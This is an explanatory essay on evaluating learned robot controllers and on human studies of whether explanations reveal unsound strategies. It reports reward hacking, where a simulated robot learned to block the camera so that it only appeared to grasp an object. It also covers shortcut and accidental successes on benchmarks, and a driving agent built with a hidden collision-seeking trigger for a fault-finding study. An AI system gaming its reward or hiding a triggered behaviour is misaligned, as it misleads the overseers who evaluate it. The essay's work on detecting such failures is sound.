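Agents that control every movement can perform poorly at physical contact. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Agent as Policy with Opus 5.5 on the part of RoboDojo that covers varied physical interaction in new scenes. It succeeded in 10.0% of episodes, compared with 62.5% for their own system, in which an agent plans the task and moves the gripper near an object, then calls a version of π0.5 to make contact. Their system also succeeded in 98.4% of episodes in randomised scenes of another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0.

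People can still read the agent's plan, its choice of object and its short command, such as "Pick up the stapler with the left arm", but not why the fingers close where they do, because the learned policy decides that. The command explains the movement no better than any other instruction to a VLA would, and the tests with red and blue objects showed that a VLA may respond to a word without checking the scene. On an insertion task, the unexplained movements would include those made when the peg meets the rim.

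Fang and colleagues describe where their policy works instead of giving its reasons. They trained it on contact from varied starting positions and gave the agent a rule to start it 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point. When the gripper started within 4 cm of the training paths, the policy alone succeeded in at least 82.2% of trials. Beyond 6 cm, it succeeded in 59.1%. The agent made 91.1% of its first handovers within 4 cm. An operator can use such a boundary without knowing how the policy grasps, but it covers only distance. If the policy relied on a mark, an operator could not tell from the boundary whether it would work on plates from a new tool.

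The researchers then retrained the policy on the system's own successful episodes, so that the agent could hand over to it earlier. This cut the cost of calling the language model by 41.3% on RoboTwin 2.0 without lowering success. In one episode before retraining, the agent moved the gripper above a cup, called the policy for the grasp, and carried the cup to a coaster with motions it had planned itself. After retraining, in an episode from the same scene, the policy did the whole task in a single call. The saving came from having the policy do the carrying and placing that the agent had previously planned in readable steps. To find the reasons for those motions, an evaluator again has to change the scene or intervene on the policy's activations.

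## Cases in which a controller found its own way to do the task

Most learned controllers don't output reasons for their actions, so the people who train them usually start by watching what the robot does. Sometimes the robot uses a method nobody planned, and they have to decide whether it is a good one without an expert's account to compare it with.

### Turning a peg by dropping it

In the DeepMind experiment with the star-shaped peg, the robot developed two ways of turning a peg that its gripper could not turn directly. It either dropped the peg, preferably onto the basket's sloping sides, where a peg is more likely to flip, or poked the faces of the tip until the peg rolled over.

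Poking became rarer as training went on. Vezzani and colleagues explain that poking could push the force at the wrist over the safety limit, which ended the episode, and that it generally took longer than several drops. An episode lasted at most 600 steps, or 30 seconds. The engineers had foreseen neither strategy, but the time limit and the force limit they had set to protect their equipment led the controller to favor dropping over poking.

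The best evidence that the robot turned the peg for a good reason is that its behaviour differed between the two starting positions. It quickly inserted the peg when the tip already matched the hole, but otherwise turned the peg first, several times if necessary. A robot that had learned a fixed routine of lifting and dropping would have dropped the peg in both cases.

After 21 days of training on one arm, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials when the tip started the right way round and in 73% when it did not. A new policy that also learned from the recorded data reached 90% in both cases. In most failures the robot ran out of time, because a drop works only by luck. If half of all drops left the peg the right way round, four drops would be enough in 94% of episodes. Relying on luck is sound here because a failed drop does little harm, and the robot can detect the result and try again.

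The policy's inputs reveal a weakness that is hard to see by watching the robot. They included the peg's pose, the arm's joint angles and velocities, and the forces at the wrist, but not the position of the hole. The hole never moved, so the policy must have learned where it was. If someone moved the hole by a few centimetres, the robot would presumably take the peg to the old place, even though its way of turning the peg would still work. A controller can therefore have a sound reason for one part of a task and rely on a memorised position for another.

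### A grasp that only looked like one

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind described a simulated robot that was trained to grasp an object using human judgments instead of a written reward formula. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and a network that learned to predict their choices supplied the reward. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers then added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

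The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Here the reward itself was wrong, because the evaluators judged from a single view. A second measurement, such as a view from the side or the object's height after the hand had risen, would have exposed the trick. In the peg experiment, the reward depended on the measured position of the peg relative to the hole, which is harder to fake than appearance.

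Attribution would probably not have helped. A policy has to use an object's position to hide it from the camera, so attribution could score the inputs much the same as for a real grasp. The two policies differ in what their actions do to the object, which a heatmap does not show.

The same problem can arise when a model replaces the human evaluators. Saurabh and colleagues tested vision-language models as judges of robot videos and found that they sometimes counted an almost finished task as a success. Training a policy on such labels would reward any behavior that the model mistakes for success.

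### Genuine successes by unintended routes

A robot can also actually reach the goal, but in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents 35 simulated tasks that call for physical intuition, such as sliding a thin plate over the edge of a table to grip it. The paper tests π0.5, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy (a smaller network trained from scratch), each trained on 200 demonstrations per task. Each policy attempted each task 100 times, and the simulator's state determined whether an attempt succeeded.

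In one task, the robot has to topple a row of dominoes so that the last one pushes a slab at least 5 cm. Touching the slab counts as failure. π0.5 succeeded in 73% of attempts and Diffusion Policy in 70%, but the researchers watched the runs and saw that the robot sometimes knocked over dominoes in the middle of the row instead of starting with the first one. The designers had foreseen that a robot might push the slab directly and had forbidden it, but they had no rule against starting in the middle of the row.

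The shortcut is a fault if the task is meant to test whether the policy can exploit a chain reaction, because the 73% is then weaker evidence of that ability than it appears. If the only goal is to move the slab, there is no reason to object to it. Knocking over a later domino would even work where the intended method failed if there were a gap near the start of the row.

Other successes were accidents. In a two-arm task, one arm must lift an upside-down bowl by suction and pass it to the other, which turns it upright. π0.5 succeeded in 27% of attempts, but in some of these the handover failed and the bowl happened to land upright. The check on the final state counted these as successes, as the checks in LIBERO did when a closing door pushed the object into a cabinet.

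A third task shows how expecting a particular method can mislead an evaluator. The robot has to lift a cube while every camera image is rotated by 180 degrees, though its controls work normally. When Maurya and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to identify the obstacles, it never identified the rotation. But when controlling the robot from images alone, it succeeded in 30% of attempts, sometimes after discovering by trial that its movements went the wrong way. When the researchers also gave it the cube's position, it moved straight to those coordinates and succeeded every time.

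The model moved straight to the cube without converting the coordinates to the rotated view. This strategy was sound because the controls were never rotated, so a correct position needed no conversion, and the intended lesson was unnecessary. The missing conversion was nonetheless counted as a failure of reasoning.

The researchers also changed one physical feature of some tasks after training. The table shows success rates in percent, before and after the change.

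| Task | Change | π0.5 | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topple dominoes | Row turned by 45 degrees | 73 → 52 | 70 → 60 |
| Grasp a swinging ball | Direction of swing turned by 45 degrees | 28 → 40 | 35 → 0 |
| Balance a rod on a ridge | Rod and ridge at new angles | 71 → 12 | 28 → 4 |
| Recover after the gripper slips | Two slips instead of one | 22 → 8 | 44 → 56 |

(The main text describes the change in the balancing task as a shift in the rod's centre of mass, while the appendix gives the new angles.)

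Maurya and colleagues conclude that the policies rely heavily on memorised patterns. The balancing result and Diffusion Policy's collapse on the swinging ball both support this conclusion, because the policies had learned to move to a few likely grasping positions. π0.5's improvement on the same task does not fit it, although even with 100 attempts under each condition, a rise from 28% to 40% could be chance. The domino strategies mostly kept working after the change, whether or not the designers had intended them. A method that departs from the designers' plan is therefore not necessarily less robust than one that follows it.

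### A hand that adjusts as it works

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project in which a five-fingered hand manipulated the cube after training only in simulation. An ordinary program computed which faces to turn. The designers also had the hand always bring the required face to the top before turning it, because turning the top face was far easier. The policy had to find the finger movements. It received a reward for progress towards each step, a bonus of 5 for completing it, and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

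The researchers tested whether the policy still worked on a real hand, which differs from any simulation, rather than judging its finger movements against an ideal. To prepare the policy for this difference, they trained it with automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of variation in friction, sizes, delays and other properties whenever the policy performs well enough.

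They measured the effect on a simpler task, turning a block to one requested orientation after another, with a maximum of 50 successes in a row. Each real-hand figure is an average over ten trials.

| Policy | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Variation chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic variation, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic variation, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

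The first two policies were almost equally good in simulation, but on the real hand one did about five times as well as the other. A policy from the group's earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand, but it averaged 4.0 when the researchers ran it again after modifying the hardware. These results are a physical example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers.

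Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to learn, which they call emergent meta-learning. Its weights stay fixed after training, but its memory changes as it handles the cube, and they propose that this lets it adapt to the particular hand and cube. To test the idea in simulation, they wiped the memory, altered the physics or disabled a joint partway through an episode. The policy slowed down and then recovered speed. On the real hand, it could still perform most of the movements with a rubber glove over the hand or with two fingers tied together.

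The researchers also found patterns in the memory that went with recognisable skills, such as flipping the cube or turning its top face. Like other probing results, these patterns do little to explain why the fingers move as they do within a skill. The disturbance tests are stronger evidence, because a policy that replayed a fixed sequence could not recover. They support the claim that the policy adapts, but they don't show which sensations it adapts to.

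### Looking inside to explain failures

Yin, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning In-Hand Translation Using Tactile Skin With Shear and Normal Force Sensing*, trained a four-fingered hand to slide objects along its palm. A hand does this with a finger gait, a repeated cycle in which fingers push, lift and return. The designers expected gaits and included penalties in the reward to produce them, but they did not specify how a gait should change for a hammer or a half-full bottle.

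Training had two stages, both in simulation. A controller first learned the task with information that a real hand lacks, including the object's mass and friction. A network compressed this information into eight numbers. The researchers then froze the controller and trained a second network to estimate the eight numbers from recent joint movements and touch sensors on the palm. Versions of this second network received different kinds of touch reading, and one received none. Since all versions used the same controller, any difference in behaviour came from the estimates.

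With the hand level, the version without touch moved a water bottle 10.8 cm on average, farther than any version with touch. With the hand tilted by 5 degrees, it failed in all five trials, while every version with touch succeeded in at least four. At 10 degrees, only the version that sensed both pressure and the direction of sideways force moved the bottle at all, by an average of 1.4 cm. (The researchers counted any movement in the right direction within two minutes as a success.)

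Yin and colleagues compared gaits by plotting each joint's angle against its speed. A repeated movement traces a loop on such a plot, and if the movement varies from cycle to cycle, the loop crosses a fixed line at different points. These crossings were 35% more spread out for the version with the fullest touch sensing than for the version without touch. The researchers suggest that this reflects adaptation and may contribute to success. Their caution is justified, because a hand that struggles or slips would also vary its movements. Changing the object's weight mid-trial would show whether the gait changes in response.

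They also examined the eight estimated numbers using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. The estimates were widely scattered in the trials that failed completely and formed a dense cluster for the most successful version. This pattern is based on two failing combinations of policy and object: the bottle with the version that had no touch, and the hammer, on a hand tilted by 20 degrees, with a version that sensed sideways force but not its direction. The paper's results table lists five successes out of five for the second combination, in rows identical to those for the bottle at 5 degrees, so a copying error seems likely. t-SNE also does not reliably preserve how spread out the data are, and the object's slipping may cause the scattered estimates rather than result from them.

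In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) tested Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on real robots, in an industrial simulation without training it further. Its performance fell sharply even though the tasks and images had changed little. Using a modified version of Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps of the image regions that most influence a network's output, they traced the problem to weaknesses in how Octo generalises across images and connects instructions to their content.

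That diagnosis is plausible, since π0.5 and GR00T showed similar weaknesses, but the heatmaps alone cannot confirm it. An engineer could test it by restoring one feature of the original scene at a time, such as the background or the lighting, and checking when performance returns.

### Telling a sound strategy from a deceptive one

Checking whether the hand was holding the object would have exposed the false grasp. The check has to use a measurement that played no part in the reward, because the robot may have learned to satisfy the reward's measurement without holding the object. An engineer can choose such a measurement without knowing how the robot might cheat.

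An independent measurement cannot distinguish a robust method from a fragile one when both succeed. Telling them apart in the swinging-ball and balancing tasks required a change of conditions. The peg-inserting robot has not yet had such a test, as its socket never moved. A robot's behaviour can suggest what to change. If a robot drops pegs on a slope, for example, a flat basket is an obvious thing to try.

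Watching every run is slow, but in simulation a program could record which objects the robot touches and in what order, then flag successful runs that differ from the demonstrations. It would have flagged the dominoes knocked over in the middle of the row and the bowl that turned over by accident. If the demonstrations had shown a person rolling the peg between the fingers, it would also have flagged the dropped peg, so a person would still have to judge each flagged run.

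These cases show that training can produce sound strategies that nobody foresaw as well as deceptive ones, but not how often it produces either. The insertion result comes from one arm and two training runs, the second of which reused data from the first. Maurya and colleagues report that policies "sometimes" knocked over intermediate dominoes, but give no count. Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers write about strategies that surprise them and cannot report deceptions that nobody detects.

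Reviewing all of a policy's successes on a task would give an estimate of how often a recorded success is false. Diffusion Policy's 70% success rate on the domino task corresponds to about 70 successful runs. If a reviewer checked all of them against an independent record and found no false successes, the true rate of false successes for that policy and task would be below about 4%, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer could recognise only half of the false successes, the limit would rise to about 8%.

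## Whether explanations help people spot unsound reasons

Reviewers might recognise more false successes if they had an explanation of what the controller was doing as well as a video, but a faithful explanation is not enough. If a heatmap correctly shows that a peg policy responds to the ink mark, the reviewer still has to notice the mark, distinguish it from the hole beside it, and realise that ink should not matter. Only studies with human participants can establish whether people do this when they don't know the ideal solution. The readability measures discussed earlier cannot, because they are based on computing time and involve no human readers.

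### Opinions and performance

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish subjective measures, in which participants rate, for example, their own confidence or understanding, from objective measures, which score what participants can do with an explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a study with 70 participants, has hypotheses of both kinds. The objective one is that people given explanations will more accurately recognise why an agent failed, which researchers can mark right or wrong. The subjective ones are that these people will report more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort.

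Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers working on explanations of reinforcement learning agents rarely involve people in their studies, and tend to rely on ratings when they do. Ratings measure opinions, and they can change with the wording of a question or the choice of participants. Gyevnar and Towers propose objective tasks for finding faults, which the table applies to a peg policy.

| Task for the participant | Question about the peg policy | Main weakness |
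|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Where will the arm move now? | Can be easy to guess, and explains little when an episode has hundreds of actions |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Is it aiming for the hole or the mark? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Pick the next sub-goal | Is it about to search for the hole or to push? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
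| Find a change that would alter the action | Would the arm go elsewhere if the mark moved? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computing |

On plates from the old tool, a participant who wrongly believes that the policy follows the hole will still predict every movement correctly. The question about the mark measures whether the participant understands what the policy depends on, but it also draws attention to the mark. A participant could also correctly predict that the arm will follow the mark without seeing anything wrong with that. To measure whether people spot unsound reasons, researchers have to ask them to judge something like whether the policy will work on plates from another factory, and then run the policy on those plates to check.

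### Which behaviour people get to see

Showing people videos of a policy is the simplest way to explain it, but badly chosen videos can mislead them. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2021), Frost, Watkins and colleagues recruited workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them ten videos of an agent moving through a grid of four connected rooms. The agent usually reached its goal when it started in the room where it had trained, but usually failed when it started in the test room.

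One group saw randomly chosen runs from the training room. Another saw runs that included the moments when the agent was most certain of its next move. The third saw what the researchers call counterfactual runs, in which a separate program first walked the agent to a random reachable place and the video showed what the agent did from there. Participants then saw the agent start in the test room and had to pick the true continuation from three videos. One wrong video showed an agent that always succeeded, and the other an agent that failed in a visibly different way.

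Participants, ten per group, answered correctly 4% of the time after watching random videos, 15% after videos of certain moments, and 36% after counterfactual videos. Guessing would have given 33%. Many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere, which probably explains why people who had watched the agent only where it worked did far worse than chance. The counterfactual videos corrected this mistake but did not bring people much above chance. In a second task, other participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point. They were right 63% to 69% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

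This method can show only situations the agent could reach in its training environment. The arm cannot separate a plate's mark from its hole, so the reviewer would never see the peg policy's fault.

Judging two policies side by side may be easier. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) analysed data from 280 participants who trained an agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and a program replaced it with whichever agent in a small bank agreed most often with their corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. Three groups then saw the old and new agents and chose which to keep. One group saw both agents on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most.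 A fourth group saw no comparison and had to accept each update.

The researchers judged the choices by each agent's average score over 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, participants who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar board did so only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. This gap of 31 points is large, but the statistical tests counted each choice separately even though each person made several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

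Participants' ratings did not reflect this gap. Average satisfaction was 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the board with the largest difference. Participants also rated the familiar board higher, at 5.06 against 4.55, on whether the explanations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. Ratings alone would not have shown that the board with the largest difference was more useful.

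This approach would suit insertion, because choosing the most revealing scene requires scores but no reference solution. An engineer could run two policies on hundreds of simulated plates and show the reviewer the plate on which their success differs most. If there is no earlier version, a copy trained from a different random seed might do, since such copies can rely on different cues. Some of the plates must have misplaced marks, or the policies may perform the same on all of them.

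### Letting people test their own suspicions

In the studies above, the researchers chose what to show, whereas *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2023) lets users request clips. In the version for a simulated motorway, users fill in menus to describe how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car and finish in lane 4. In a first study of 40 people without training in logic, most could learn to match requests with clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of answers were correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

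The second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen. From then on, a second policy took over and tried to cause collisions. Thirteen graduate students had to identify the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which shows a fixed series of videos chosen for importance and variety. Participants first watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used their tool to check them.

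Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. If the choice of tool made no difference, a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur about 32% of the time. How participants reached their answers is more informative. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their first guesses, but three abandoned it for a vaguer one. They complained that they could not get the videos they needed to test their ideas. Only two of the eight ASQ-IT users guessed the trigger at first. Six revised their guesses after watching the clips they requested, and four of them improved their answers.

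However, the researchers had told participants that the car was faulty and tried to collide with others. Someone evaluating an insertion policy would get no such hint. The menus also offered only conditions that an expert had chosen, such as lanes and relative positions. Participants asked for speed and distance, which the menus lacked, so a trigger based on speed would have been much harder to find. Similarly, a menu for peg insertion that left out the mark's position would not help anyone ask about it.

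In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried to get people to think harder about a robot's behaviour. In this thesis study, 39 participants watched demonstrations by two simulated robots and learned to predict their routes on small grids. Between demonstrations, one group predicted a route and a second group also explained its prediction. A third group saw an erroneous example, a wrong route based on a common mistake by earlier participants, and had to explain the error and then give the right route.

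All participants took a test immediately, and 30 returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses, which covered test performance, retention, how well people felt they understood, and mental effort. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between tests, while the other group got slightly worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Narayan estimates that a follow-up would need at least 20 participants per group and perhaps 40.

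The study also taught the robot's policy as the correct answer. A participant could get full marks by learning to predict the robot without considering whether its choices were good. Narayan's method might help an operator anticipate a robot, but an evaluator looking for unsound reasons would need practice with policies that are wrong.

### Cues that the user does not already suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared people who knew what kind of fault to look for with people who did not. They added misleading cues to classifiers' training images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and linked each cue to one class. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often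 the model switched to the linked class. They classed models that switched more than 85% of the time as relying on the cue, and models that switched less than 10% of the time as normal.

In the human study, 200 participants rated a classifier of dog breeds from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one of two groups about possible misleading cues. Participants saw the model's predictions with a heatmap, concept scores, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or no explanation. The concept scores measured how much a prediction depended on a named concept, such as stripes. The table gives median ratings.

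| Explanation | Uninformed, normal model | Uninformed, model using the cue | Informed, normal model | Informed, model using the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who weren't told about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation they saw. Heatmaps and concept scores lowered their rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. When shown influential training images, they rated normal and faulty models the same. Only participants who were told about the cues and shown concept scores rated the faulty model below the middle. Concept scores require someone to name the concept in advance, so they work best for cues that people already suspect.

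Some heatmaps were also wrong. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On dog images, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. An evaluator who trusted such maps could reject a sound model. The methods were also poor at revealing the background blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

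*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that explanations of faulty and normal models differ, but not whether people would notice and understand the difference.

The main lesson for controllers is that an explanation helps people spot an unsound reason only if they can recognise that the cue it shows is irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a cue is misleading ultimately takes knowledge of the subject. An engineer knows enough to judge a cue involving ink but may not know enough to judge one involving contact forces.

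Some conditions make unsound reasons harder to spot in controllers. An insertion policy may rely on timing or force, which are even harder to show on an image than a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to time-series data, which include a robot's force and joint readings. A reviewer may also have to look at hundreds of maps per episode instead of one per prediction.

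But people who evaluate controllers can also change the scene, which the participants rating the dog classifier could not do. If a heatmap highlights six objects near the hole, an evaluator can move each in turn without first deciding which looks suspicious. The heatmap then only has to include the mark among the objects it highlights, because the evaluator can see whether moving the mark changes what the robot does.

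### Familiar strategies

People may approve of explanations that describe what they would do themselves. They would then approve of a policy that moves like a person but follows the mark, while one that turns its peg by dropping it would look wrong to them. Using human gaze as a standard has the same weakness, because it favours agents that attend to what people look at.

The evidence for a bias toward human-like strategies is indirect, because it concerns prior beliefs and plausible reasons in general. In Narayan's pilot tests, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Amitai and colleagues describe an ASQ-IT user who became more confident although the answer was only partly right, and attribute this to confirmation bias. The agronomist who approved a fertiliser program, although its rules differed from the rule it imitated, is a similar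 case.

The study by Solomon and colleagues provides evidence on the related question of whether agents that agree more with people are better. In the group that accepted every update, choosing the agent that best matched people's corrections raised the average score over all boards in only 65% of comparisons, and the score on the board people had just corrected in 74%. Agreement with people was therefore a useful but unreliable sign of quality, even in a game designed so that people could easily spot bad moves. It might be less reliable for a robot whose body and senses differ from a person's.

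Several study designs reduce the influence of familiarity. Researchers can score participants' answers against a known fact, such as the trigger built into the car, or against measured results, such as the average over 18 boards. They can also include unusual goals among the possible answers. Gyevnar and Towers give the example of a soldier in a simple game who might be trying either to protect a villager or to die as soon as possible. Participants who assume the agent has the goal a person would have will get some of these questions wrong.

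Narayan used a different precaution, replacing mud with yellow squares and recharging stations with green hexagons so that participants could not rely on what they knew about mud. This is a good way to measure what the demonstrations teach, but it removes the knowledge that people need to judge soundness. If a study showed the hole as a circle and the mark as a square, participants could learn that the policy follows the square, but not that following it is a mistake.

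None of these studies compared people's approval of familiar and unfamiliar strategies of equal quality. A study could do this by testing both sound and unsound versions of familiar and unfamiliar policies. For example, participants might approve each policy at the following rates (the numbers are invented).

| Strategy | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80 | 60 |
| Unfamiliar | 40 | 20 |

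Soundness raises approval by 20 points and familiarity by 40. Researchers who tested only the familiar sound policy and the unfamiliar unsound one would find a 60-point gap and could mistake all of it for an ability to spot bad reasons. Running the full study with and without explanations would show whether the explanations help people separate sound from unsound policies or only make familiar ones more convincing. The study would need a sound policy that looks strange to people, and the one that turned its peg by dropping it would be a good candidate.
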